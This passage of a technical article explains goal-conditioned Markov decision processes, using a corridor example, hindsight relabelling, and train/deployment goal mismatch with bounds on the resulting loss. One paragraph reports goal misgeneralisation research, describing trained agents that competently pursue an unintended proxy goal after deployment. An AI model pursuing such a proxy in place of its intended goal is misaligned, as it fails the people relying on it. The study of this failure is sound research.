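# Generalised Markov decision processes and the mismatch between training goals and deployment goals in reinforcement learning

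## Markov decision processes with goals

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), describes a single task with a fixed reward. Many applications require a program to handle different goals. A warehouse robot should carry a box to whichever shelf the operator names, and a self-driving car should go wherever the passenger asks.

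A generalised Markov decision process extends the ordinary model with a set of goals, a reward that depends on the goal, and a probability distribution that supplies a goal for each episode. The survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes ordinary solutions, which choose actions from the state or observation alone, from goal-conditioned ones, which must also take the goal into account. Developers choose the goals for training and users choose them afterwards, so the two may not match. A system that did well in training may then fail to reach a new goal, or may competently pursue a different goal instead.

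### The ordinary model

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the problem into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which comprises everything outside the agent. An MDP describes how the two interact. It has six parts:

- a set S of states, each describing the situation at one moment;
- a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
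- a reward function r(s,a), which assigns a number to each action in each state;
- a distribution μ over initial states;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary*, Purves, Liò and Cangea (2022) built a simulated scene in which each action changes the velocity of a moving point. They had to include velocity as well as position in the state, because position alone does not determine where the point goes next.

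A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from an initial state produces an episode, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that without a discount this sum may not exist unless episodes have a fixed length. The discount also makes earlier rewards worth more than later ones.

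The value V^π(s) is the average return that policy π obtains from state s. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the average return of an agent that takes action a first and follows π from then on. The action values of an optimal policy, written Q\*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s,a) = E[ r(s,a) + γ · max over a′ of Q\*(s′,a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

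These definitions apply, for example, to a corridor of eleven cells, numbered −5 to +5. The agent starts every episode in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step. A wall closes each end, so a move left from −5 or right from +5 leaves the agent where it is. One cell is the target. Moving into it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

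If the target is +3, the best policy moves right three times and collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. In general, the best policy's return for a target at distance d is 0.9^(d−1), which is 1 for a neighbouring cell, 0.9 at distance two, and 0.6561 at either end of the corridor. Working backwards from the target with the Bellman equation gives the same values. With target +3, moving right is worth 1 from +2, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from +1, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from 0.

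### Adding goals

The corridor with target +3 and the corridor with target −2 are two MDPs that differ only in their reward. A generalised MDP combines them into one model by making the target an input.

A Markov decision process with goals has a goal space G, the set of all goals that someone could give the policy. In the corridor, a goal is a cell. In most applications a goal fixes only part of the state, so the model also needs a map φ from states to goals, which picks out the features that the goals are about. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) describes a simulated robotic arm trained to manipulate objects. The state covered both the gripper and the object, but a goal was only the point in space where the object should end up, so φ(s) was the position of the object in state s.

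The reward function now takes the goal as an argument. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, use the common binary form:

r(s,a,g) = 1 if ‖φ(s) − g‖² ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold δ is necessary because positions in continuous space almost never match exactly. How large it should be depends on the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a push as successful if the box finished within 7 centimetres of the goal, but allowed 20 centimetres when the arm had to hit a puck across a slippery table to a goal beyond the arm's reach.

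A single-valued map φ does not suit every problem. In a scene with several objects, one state can satisfy both "red cylinder here" and "green cylinder there". Purves and colleagues instead use a relation that specifies which states satisfy which goals. The map φ is the special case in which each state satisfies exactly one goal.

The model also needs a goal distribution p(g). At the start of each episode the environment draws a goal from p(g), and that goal stays in force until the episode ends. The policy receives it together with the state, which gives a goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g). Its value function V^π(s,g) likewise depends on both. Training aims to maximise the expected return averaged over goals:

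J(π) = E over g ~ p(g) of E[ r(s₀,a₀,g) + γ·r(s₁,a₁,g) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂,g) + … ]

The inner expectation is taken over the initial state, the policy's actions and the environment's transitions. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the model as the tuple ⟨S, A, G, p_g, φ, P, r, ρ₀, γ⟩, where ρ₀ is the distribution of initial states. Other papers use the same model but introduce p(g) or φ in the text instead of the tuple.

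Suppose every cell in the corridor except the starting cell is a possible goal, and each of these ten goals has probability p(g) = 0.1. The best policy scores J = (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561)/5, or about 0.819. A policy that ignores the goal and always moves right does equally well on the five goals to the right but never reaches the five to the left, so it scores half as much, about 0.410. How well a policy does on a goal with probability zero has no effect on J.

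### What happens after the goal

The threshold reward above is 1 at every step the agent spends at the goal, so the best policy depends on whether the episode continues after arrival. ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* distinguishes episodes that continue, where it is best to reach the goal and stay there as long as possible, from episodes that end at the goal, as in the stochastic shortest path problems of operations research, where it is best to get there quickly.

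The corridor shows that whether an episode ends at the goal can change which goals are worth more. Suppose that the episode did not end there and that the agent earned 1 each time a move left it in the goal cell. The agent has no action for standing still, but at +5 it can push against the wall and collect a reward at every step. From the starting cell, goal +5 would be worth 0.6561/(1 − 0.9), or about 6.56. At goal +1 the agent would have to step off and come back, earning a reward only every other step, so the goal would be worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The farthest goal would then be worth more than the nearest one. The corridor's episodes end on arrival to prevent this.

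A model with infinitely many steps can still represent an episode that ends. In *How to Solve Contextual Goal-Oriented Problems with Offline Datasets?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) add a fictitious state that the agent enters one step after reaching the goal. The agent never leaves this state and earns no reward there. They give the reward for being in the goal state, whereas in the corridor example it is given for the move into that state. Using their convention in the corridor would multiply every value by a further 0.9, without changing how any policies compare.

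Another common convention, used by Purves and colleagues and by Andrychowicz and colleagues, gives a reward of −1 for every step that does not achieve the goal and 0 for success. In the corridor this also leaves the ranking unchanged, because each return is ten times the original one, minus ten. Reaching the goal after d moves gives a reward of −1 on each of the first d − 1, for a return of 10 × 0.9^(d−1) − 10, and never reaching it gives a return of −10.

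### The goal as part of the state

A generalised MDP is still an MDP, over a larger set of states. To see this, treat the pair (s,g) as a single state in the product set S×G. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) writes the new transition probabilities as follows, in the notation used above:

P̃((s′,g′) | (s,g), a) = P(s′|s,a) if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise

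In the new MDP, each state is a pair (s,g), where s follows the original transition probabilities and g stays fixed within an episode. The reward for action a in state (s,g) is r(s,a,g). If the initial state and the goal are independent, the initial distribution is μ(s)·p(g). The expected return in this MDP equals J(π).

Purves and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy for the MDP on S×G is also optimal for the goal-conditioned problem, so any existing reinforcement learning algorithm applies. Their one condition is that, for every goal, the actions that maximise the discounted reward must be the ones that achieve the goal in the fewest steps.

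The reduction does not guarantee that learning about one goal helps with another. For the corridor, it produces 11 × 10 = 110 state–goal pairs, which form ten separate corridors of eleven cells, with no action leading from one corridor to another. An algorithm that stores a separate value for each pair would have to learn every corridor from scratch. The theory of ordinary MDPs also does not guarantee that a policy that has mastered ten goals will behave sensibly on an eleventh. If learning does carry over between goals, it is because of how the learner represents goals or reuses data.

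Conversely, ICLR Blogposts shows how to turn any reward-maximising MDP, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, into a problem with one goal. The construction adds permanent success and failure states. After each action, the original process continues with probability γ, jumps to the success state with probability (1 − γ)·r(s,a), and otherwise jumps to the failure state. The chance of ending in the success state then equals (1 − γ) times the expected return, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. Goals are therefore no less expressive than rewards, although the resulting problem has a single goal and its transitions contain all the information from the reward.

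### Goals as one kind of context

The contextual MDP is a wider model that covers goal-dependent rewards and other ways in which episodes can differ. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, each episode has a context c, which is drawn from a distribution p(c) and stays fixed until the episode ends. The context may affect the reward, the transitions, the initial state and what the agent observes. A policy's expected return is averaged over contexts, just as J(π) is averaged over goals.

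In their example of a self-driving car, the context includes the destination, which determines the reward. It also includes the weather and time of day, which alter what the cameras record, the road surface, which alters how the car responds, and the city, which alters where the journey begins. A generalised MDP is the special case in which the context is a goal, the policy can observe it, and it affects only the reward. If the policy could not see the goal, it would face a partially observable problem and would have to infer the goal from the rewards.

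Fan and colleagues study a class of problems that lies between the two models. The context is an instruction such as "Deliver goods to a warehouse in the Bay area", and the learner succeeds by reaching any state in a set of acceptable ones. It does not know in advance which states belong to the set. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is the case where the context is the target itself. In both settings, the transitions do not depend on the context, so experience from one task is informative about the dynamics of all the others.

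### Names for the model

Researchers use several names for an MDP with a goal space and a goal-dependent reward. Yang and colleagues call it a goal-augmented MDP, ICLR Blogposts calls it a goal-conditioned MDP, and *SHIRO* (2022) calls it a "Universal MDP".

The name "generalized MDP" also has an older, unrelated use, for a model that has no set of goals. Szepesvári and Littman (1996) introduced this model in *Generalized Markov Decision Processes*. It includes ordinary MDPs, risk-averse decision problems and two-player games as special cases. A later summary in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, also headed *Generalized Markov Decision Processes*, gives the tuple as ⟨X, A, R, ⊕, ⊗⟩, where X is the set of states, ⊕ replaces the expectation in the Bellman equation and ⊗ replaces the maximum.

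### Learning values for many goals

The most direct way to train a goal-conditioned policy is to learn the action values Q(s,a,g) and choose the action with the highest value for the given goal. After each transition from s to s′, the learner moves Q(s,a,g) towards the target r(s,a,g) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′,g), which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the goal held fixed. If the transition ends the episode, the target is the reward alone.

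*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is learning. It transferred knowledge between goals and outperformed ordinary Q-learning, which uses the update above without the goal, in a moderately large artificial domain with random transitions. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced separate value functions with one function V(s,g;θ), where θ are learned parameters. The technique converts the state and the goal into separate vectors and learns to predict values from the pair. Because similar goals can have similar vectors, the function can estimate values for a goal it has not encountered, though the accuracy of these estimates has to be tested.

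Binary rewards make this kind of learning slow or impossible. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a random target pattern, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that explores at random will almost never hit the target and will have nothing to learn from, because every reward it receives will be −1. A more informative reward, such as the distance to the goal, solves the toy problem. In the robot tasks, however, none of the distance-based rewards that the team tried led to a successful policy. They suggest that this is because such rewards differ from the success condition and penalise clumsy early movements, so that the arm sometimes learned not to touch the box.

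### Hindsight relabelling

Their solution was to change the goal after the episode. When an episode fails to reach its goal, the learner can store it as if the state it did reach had been the goal.

Suppose that training cuts corridor episodes off after four moves, that the goal is +3, and that an untrained policy wanders from 0 to +1, back to 0, then to −1 and −2. The original episode contains no reward. With −2 as the goal, the same four moves become a success:

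| Move | Reward with the original goal, +3 | Reward with the relabelled goal, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 → −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 → −2 | 0 | 1 |

The learner can now apply the value update to the relabelled moves, starting from the last. With goal −2, moving left is worth 1 from cell −1, 0.9 from cell 0 and 0.81 from cell +1. Moving right from cell 0 is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. For goal −2 the policy will therefore correctly go left from cell 0, even though the episode began by moving right and was never an attempt to reach −2.

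Relabelling is legitimate because the goal influences which actions the agent takes but not their effects. The move from −1 to −2 would have had the same result under any goal. The method requires that the designer can compute φ(s) and the reward for any goal, and that the learning algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen.

In the bit-flipping problem, a standard deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network, solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. In the three robot tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up and placing a box), the baseline algorithm solved none of the tasks without relabelling but reached nearly all of the attempted goals with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that training on many goals was faster than training on one, even if only one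 goal mattered.

The simplest substitute goal is the final state of the episode, as in the table. The best results came from giving each move four or eight substitute goals, taken from states the agent reached later in the same episode. Goals chosen at random from the whole of training did worse. Relabelling can also be unreliable on harder problems. Purves and colleagues tested it on a row of nine five-valued digits, a problem with roughly 17.6 million states, and two of their six training runs appeared to learn nothing. A variant that favours the goals on which the current value estimates are most wrong learned faster and more consistently. The basic technique remains in use. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) combines it with a learner that stores rules instead of neural network weights.

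### Imitation

Imitation does not use value estimates. Given recorded episodes and their goals, the learner adjusts the policy to make the recorded action in each state more probable. Relabelling supplies the goals if the recordings have none or the original attempts failed.

Plain imitation also copies the agent's mistakes. In the relabelled corridor episode, the agent left cell 0 twice, once to the right and once to the left. A policy that imitates this episode will go each way from cell 0 half the time when the goal is −2.

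Yang and colleagues therefore weight the examples using the advantage, A(s,a,g) = r(s,a,g) + γV(s′,g) − V(s,g), which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Each example receives a weight proportional to exp(βA), where the constant β sets how strongly the weighting favours good actions, and the learner discards examples whose advantage falls below a cut-off. With the best policy's values for goal −2, moving left from 0 has advantage 0 and moving right has advantage 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. If β is 10, the imitating policy goes left about 85% of the time, and a cut-off anywhere between the two advantages would remove the wrong move. Because the weights depend on a learned value function, weighted imitation combines imitation with value learning.

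When they use relabelled data, both methods train on a different mix of goals from the one in J(π). The designer's p(g) determines which goals the agent attempts, but the substitute goals are places the agent reached. Early in training these are mostly easy goals close to the start, and harder ones appear as the policy improves. A corridor policy that drifts left will get more practice on the left-hand goals, even if p(g) gives both sides equal probability.

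## The assumption that training and deployment goals match

The objective J(π) contains a single goal distribution, p(g). Developers draw training goals from it and also judge the finished policy by its average return over it. That average predicts how well the policy will serve its users only if they ask for the same goals. Studying what happens when they do not requires two distributions: p_train(g), the probabilities of goals in training, and p_deploy(g), their probabilities once the policy is in use. What matters to users is then

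J_deploy(π) = E over g ~ p_deploy of V^π(g)

where V^π(g) is the policy's average return for goal g from the usual starting states.

The matching assumption has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form requires only that every goal users ask for has positive probability in training. The stronger form also requires each goal to be as frequent in deployment as it was in training, so p_deploy = p_train. A warehouse robot that trained equally on every shelf but is mostly sent to one of them satisfies only the weaker form.

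### Where the assumption enters

The assumption enters training when the program draws a goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues begin every episode by drawing an initial state and a goal together from a distribution p(s₀,g). *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), a paper on using human feedback to guide exploration, states, "We assume sampling access to p(g)". The learner can therefore practise on any number of goals from the distribution on which it will be scored. *MapGo* (2021) distinguishes desired goals, which are the tasks to solve, from behavioural goals, which the agent pursues while it collects data. The two are generally the same unless someone designs a mechanism for selecting goals.

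Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) designed such a mechanism in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They aim for the highest average probability of success over a test distribution of goals, which they assume is uniform for simplicity. During training, however, their method favours goals that the current policy reaches between 10% and 90% of the time, because harder goals provide almost no reward to learn from and easier ones leave little room for improvement. The training distribution therefore differs from the test distribution by design, and it changes as the policy improves.

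In offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of recordings, some papers drop the stronger form of the assumption and keep something close to the weaker one. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) assumes no access to the distribution of evaluation goals, but requires a policy that can reach any goal in the dataset. Yang and colleagues report that earlier offline work had mostly tested policies on goals of this kind.

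Evaluation also requires choosing a goal distribution. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning, gives each task five fixed pairs of a starting state and a goal. It runs the policy several times on each pair, with small random changes to both states, and reports the average success rate. This score predicts success in deployment if users ask for goals like these five about equally often.

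### The case for the assumption

Some applications have a fixed list of tasks. If a warehouse has forty shelves and the robot will only visit those forty, a developer can train on all of them and test each one. The developer may even be able to use the order records to find how often the robot will visit each shelf.

When test goals and users' goals come from the same distribution, there is also a statistical guarantee on how accurately a policy's performance can be measured. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a developer runs a finished policy on n fresh episodes, with goals drawn independently from p_deploy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average return differs from J_deploy(π) by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 episodes and ε = 0.05, this is about 1.3%. The guarantee holds for any policy and any environment, but not if the test goals come from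 a different distribution than the users' goals. It also doesn't imply that training has produced a good policy.

The third argument is that researchers need to compare algorithms. Park and colleagues complain that earlier papers often built their own tasks to show off a particular ability, which left it unclear how the methods ranked or whether gaining a new ability weakened an old one. Fixed datasets and test goals remove that uncertainty. A researcher who changed the goals for each algorithm would not know whether a difference in scores came from the algorithm or the goals.

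### Why the assumption is restrictive

Unless users must choose from a fixed list, they will state goals that nobody wrote down in advance. A goal-conditioned policy is appealing because it accepts any goal in G, and G is usually much larger than the set of goals its developers thought of.

Training on all of G is often impractical. A robot that can put each of ten objects in any of ten places has ten billion possible goals. Even when the goals fill a modest continuous region, as in the locomotion tasks of Florensa and colleagues, an untrained policy earns no reward on most of them, so sampling goals uniformly wastes much of the training.

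Other goals, such as treating a patient who has not yet fallen ill, cannot be practised before deployment. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars may be able to train only in certain cities or in restricted weather, and that current deep reinforcement learning is often not safe or efficient enough to learn in the real world.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Deployment can depart from training in four ways, and each requires something different of the policy:

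- changed frequencies, where users ask for the training goals but in other proportions;
- new goals, which had no probability in training;
- new pairings, where the starting state and the goal are both familiar but never occurred together;
- unannounced changes, where the goal is no longer the one that the policy receives as input.

*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) notes that the goal distribution does not affect goal-conditioned values. Changing how often each goal occurs therefore changes only how much each value counts in the average. A policy that is optimal for every training goal remains optimal after such a change.

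A high average return can hide a failure on a rare goal. Suppose the corridor goal +5 has probability 0.01 in training, and a policy handles every other goal perfectly but never reaches +5. It loses only 0.01 × 0.6561, or about 0.007, in average training return. If users then ask only for +5, its return is 0. A policy needs to be competent on each goal separately to be safe against changes in how often each goal occurs.

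The training algorithm can itself cause a mismatch between the policy's inputs in training and at deployment. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method, SSGC, that gives the policy the coordinates of intermediate subgoals during training and those of the final goal at deployment. These coordinates may have different distributions, and performance degraded at deployment. The paper's alternative gives the policy only a direction in a learned space. The direction to a well-chosen subgoal is close to the direction to the final goal, so the input changes less.

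To reach **new goals**, a policy must have learned a relationship between goals and actions that holds outside the training set. Florensa and colleagues assume that a policy with enough practice in one area of the goal space will handle other goals there and occasionally reach goals nearby. Neither assumption covers distant goals. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a larger gap, with training goals from one quadrant of a robot's workspace and test goals from all four. A standard contrastive method and a version with built-in rotational symmetry both did worse than when training covered the whole workspace, but the symmetric version did better than the standard one.

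New goals can also combine familiar parts. *Regression Planning Networks* (Xu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2019) tests the policy on goals that do not appear in training but are built from the same kinds of subgoal, such as an open fridge or a pot on a stove. Success then depends on whether the policy can break an unfamiliar goal into steps it knows.

**New pairings** combine a starting state and a goal that both appeared in training, but never together. Suppose corridor training uses only two tasks, from 0 to +3 and from +5 to 0, and a user then asks the agent to go from +5 to +3. A policy that always moves right when the goal is +3 did perfectly in training, but from +5 it pushes against the wall forever. It needed to learn to choose its action based on both the state and the goal.

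What an agent can learn through ordinary exploration depends on which states it can visit while pursuing its goal. An agent that starts at 0 on a line with goal +3 can stray to −2 and learn the way back, but it can never experience +5, because the episode ends at +3. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) call a test task reachable if it starts from a state that the agent could have visited in training, where the state includes the goal and the layout. They trained agents on 40 tasks in a small grid of four rooms. More exploration barely changed the training return, but it raised the return on both reachable tasks, which had new starting positions, and unreachable tasks, which had new room layouts.

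In an **unannounced change**, the reward changes but the policy's input stays the same. For example, an operator might renumber the shelves without updating the robot, so the instruction "shelf 3" now refers to a different place. Better generalisation from the stated goal cannot solve this, because the stated goal is wrong. The policy needs other evidence of what the user wants, such as feedback during the episode, and a memory to store it.

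### Two policies with the same training return

Suppose that training goals in the corridor are uniform on the five cells from +1 to +5, and that every episode starts in cell 0. One policy moves towards the goal. Another ignores the goal and always moves right. Both reach every training goal by the shortest route, so both obtain the best possible training return, 0.819. Their returns at deployment depend on which goals the users choose:

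| Deployment goals | Move towards the goal | Always move right | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 to +5, equally likely | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| All ten non-zero cells, equally likely | 0.819 | 0.410 | 0.819 |
| Only +5 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |

If the users ask only for +5, both policies remain optimal. Their return is lower than in training only because +5 is farther away than the average training goal.

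These policies earn the same return in training because they take the same action in every situation that arises there. Training for longer would only add episodes in which they act identically. Random exploration does not separate them either. If the agent strays into the left half while its goal is on the right, both policies move right from there, and the episode ends before the agent can get past the goal.

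Many other policies also get this score. A deterministic policy for the corridor has to choose an action for 100 combinations of goal and cell, since there are ten goals and ten cells other than the goal. The training return depends on only 15 of these choices, those made in the cells from the start up to the cell before the goal, for each of the five training goals. The other 85 don't affect it, so 2⁸⁵ policies, or about 4 × 10²⁵, share the top score. Hindsight relabelling can narrow the choice, because storing an episode that strays to −2 under that goal in effect adds a left-hand goal to the training set.

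Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, observed the same ambiguity in a learned policy. Their agent guessed the item of clothing in a picture until it was right, with a penalty of −1 for each wrong guess. A deep Q-network learned to repeat its first guess forever, which brought no penalty on the training pictures. The team compared it with a variant that guessed at random after a mistake and another that tried the labels in order of confidence. All three performed equally well in training, but the two variants did better on new pictures.

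A policy's training behaviour also doesn't determine which goal it is pursuing. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as the set of reward functions for which the agent's training actions are optimal. A policy that learns an unintended member of this set may pursue it competently after deployment, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risky kind of shift as one in which the share of situations that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy rises from α in training to β at deployment. For the corridor's left-hand goals, α is 0 and β is one half.

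### One policy that is optimal throughout

A test of generalisation is hard to interpret if no policy could have passed it. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) therefore propose that a benchmark should have at least one policy that is optimal in all of its training and test tasks. Supervised learning usually satisfies this. For example, changing the brightness of a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label.

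A hidden parameter can violate the condition. Irpan and Song give the example of simulated robot tasks that differ in gravity or friction. If the policy receives only the joints' current positions and velocities, it cannot adjust its actions to the strength of gravity, although the best actions depend on it. To fix this, designers can add the parameter to the state or give the policy a history of states and actions from which it can infer the parameter.

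A generalised MDP applies the first remedy to goals, so a single policy can be optimal for every goal. This remains true under changed frequencies, new goals and new pairings, as long as the transitions and the meaning of each goal stay the same. In the corridor, "move towards the goal" is optimal in all three cases. Yang and colleagues similarly assume that the expert policy is stable between training and testing, because a learner cannot generalise from an expert that does not generalise itself. Irrelevant changes in appearance are also harmless in principle. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies robots that face new backgrounds, and shows that the same policy can be optimal in all of them if each image still determines the underlying state.

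An unannounced change can break the condition. Suppose the policy always receives the goal +3, but the real target is sometimes +3 and sometimes −3. In cell 0 the policy receives the same input in both cases, but the best action is right for +3 and left for −3. If the two targets are equally likely, always moving right gives an average return of 0.81/2 = 0.405. A policy with memory can do better by moving right three times and turning back if the episode has not ended. It then reaches −3 on its ninth move, for a return of 0.9⁸, or about 0.430. Its average over the two targets is about 0.620. No policy can beat this average without further information, but one given the correct target would get 0.81. If the target had moved from +3 to +5 instead, always moving right would have been optimal before and after the change.

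Irpan and Song acknowledge that a policy that performs well on average may be enough in practice, for example if the aim is robustness. But they object that the best policy for the training tasks may then not be the one the designer wants, which undermines theoretical analyses that start from a training optimum.

Even when a policy that is optimal everywhere exists, training may not find it. Both corridor policies maximise the training return, but only one is optimal for the left-hand goals. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate a further difficulty using the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a map, which always works if the robot reads it correctly. With a limited number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read all their maps perfectly, so standard training favours the map.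 In a new zoo, it may misread the map more than 5% of the time, and looking through the windows would then be the better choice.

A perfect map reader would be optimal in every zoo, so the condition of Irpan and Song holds. But the robot cannot learn to read maps perfectly from so few examples. This can happen even if the new zoos come from the same distribution as the training zoos, so the strong form of the matching assumption does not make the training optimum the best choice either. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the robot should act as if part of the state were hidden, because it is uncertain how its training experience applies to the new zoo.

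### Zero-shot policy transfer and the generalisation gap

Kirk and colleagues provide a general definition for problems in which training and test tasks differ. A zero-shot policy transfer problem consists of a contextual MDP M with context set C, and two subsets of C, C_train and C_test. The learner may interact with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps and episodes. Its aim is to produce a policy that maximises

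R(π, M|C_test)

which is the expected return when contexts come from C_test. "Zero-shot" means that the policy receives no further training on the test contexts. It may use what it has observed earlier in the same episode, so the policy with memory in the last corridor example qualifies. In a variant with controllable contexts, the learner can also change how often each training context occurs, but cannot go outside C_train.

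For goals, the context is g, or the pair (s₀,g) if new pairings of start state and goal matter. For unannounced changes, the context includes a part that the policy cannot see. The definition is less suited to changes in frequency. It restricts a single distribution p(c) to C_train or C_test and rescales it, so if the two sets are the same, the frequencies are too. A change in frequency alone requires separate distributions p_train and p_deploy.

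The survey measures the drop in performance with the generalisation gap:

GenGap(π) = R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test)

Irpan and Song use the same difference for a narrower case, in which the training tasks are a random sample from the full distribution. In the corridor, with right-hand goals in training and all ten goals at deployment, the gap is 0 for the policy that moves towards the goal and 0.410 for the policy that always moves right.

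A policy can have a small gap and still be poor. A third corridor policy picks a direction at random in cell 0 and then keeps going. It reaches each goal half the time, so it scores 0.410 both in training and at deployment, a gap of 0. The policy that always moves right also scores 0.410 at deployment, but its gap is 0.410. The random policy has the smaller gap only because it did worse in training.

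A large gap does not prove that anything went wrong, either. If users only ask for +5, the policy that moves towards the goal has a gap of 0.819 − 0.656 = 0.163, although no policy could do better. If they only ask for +1, its gap is −0.181. Kirk and colleagues warn that the size of the gap may be uninformative when training and test rewards are not comparable, and goals at different distances are a simple example. Regret, the best achievable return minus the policy's return, avoids this problem because it compares both returns on the same goals. The policy's regret is 0 for both +5 and +1. However, computing regret requires the best achievable return, which is easy to find in a corridor but usually unknown elsewhere.

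Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance on specific kinds of problem as the main measure, supplemented by the gap between training and test performance. The gap can break ties between algorithms with similar test scores. It can also matter to a user who values predictability over the highest expected return, because a small gap gives more assurance that an algorithm will perform in use much as it did in training.

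## Bounds on the loss when goals change

In the corridor, the policies "always move right" and "move towards the goal" gave identical training records, so any guarantee based on those records has to allow for the worse policy. Most known guarantees bound the loss by a constant times a measure of the distance between the training and deployment goals. Their usefulness depends largely on which measure they use.

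### The bound for a fixed policy

Take a policy π whose return on every goal lies between 0 and V_max, and write J_train(π) for its average return over p_train. The change in its average return is

J_train(π) − J_deploy(π) = Σ_g (p_train(g) − p_deploy(g)) · V^π(g)

Only goals that become rarer contribute to a loss, and each contributes at most V_max times the probability that it loses. The total probability that these goals lose is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

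TV(p_train, p_deploy) = ½ Σ_g |p_train(g) − p_deploy(g)|

This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no goal in common. Swapping the two distributions gives the same limit for a gain, so

|J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)| ≤ V_max · TV(p_train, p_deploy)

Suppose again that corridor training uses the five right-hand goals and users ask for all ten. Each right-hand goal drops from probability 0.2 to 0.1, so the distance is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The largest return is 1, so the bound is also 0.5. The policy that always moves right loses 0.819 − 0.410 ≈ 0.41. It would lose the full 0.5 if every right-hand goal were worth 1, but the farther ones are worth less.

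In this example, the training distribution is the deployment distribution restricted to some of its goals and rescaled. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses the same setup with whole MDPs instead of goals. If the training tasks have total probability M at deployment, the distance between the two distributions is 1 − M. A developer who covers 99% of what users ask for, in the right proportions, can therefore lose at most 1% of V_max.

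Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, apply the bound to models that answer questions about images and may receive the same question in a new format. They note that the bound is tight, meaning some policies lose exactly this much. They also construct two policies that are optimal in training but differ on an unseen format, because one follows the new instructions and the other keeps using an old format. Their test rewards differ by the probability of the unseen format times the range of the reward. The corridor policies differ by 0.41 for the same reason, and their limit is also 0.5.

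The bound compares a policy with itself, so it does not show how far the policy falls short of the best one. But the same argument applies to regret, because the regret on each goal also lies between 0 and V_max. The average regret at deployment is therefore at most the average regret in training plus V_max · TV. In the corridor, this bound is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

### A bound for imitation learning

Yang and colleagues start one step earlier, with a policy that has yet to learn from recordings by weighted imitation. Write π_E for an expert policy and π̂_E for the surrogate that the learner imitates in its place, which is the recorded behaviour after weighting. By their Theorem 3.1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of V^π_E(s₀,g) − V^π(s₀,g) over deployment pairs of start state and goal is at most

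2R_max/(1 − γ)² × (imitation loss + expert estimation gap + distribution shift + sample-size term)

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step. The four terms are:

- the imitation loss, which is the average disagreement between the learned policy and the surrogate on the training data, where disagreement means the total variation distance between their action probabilities;
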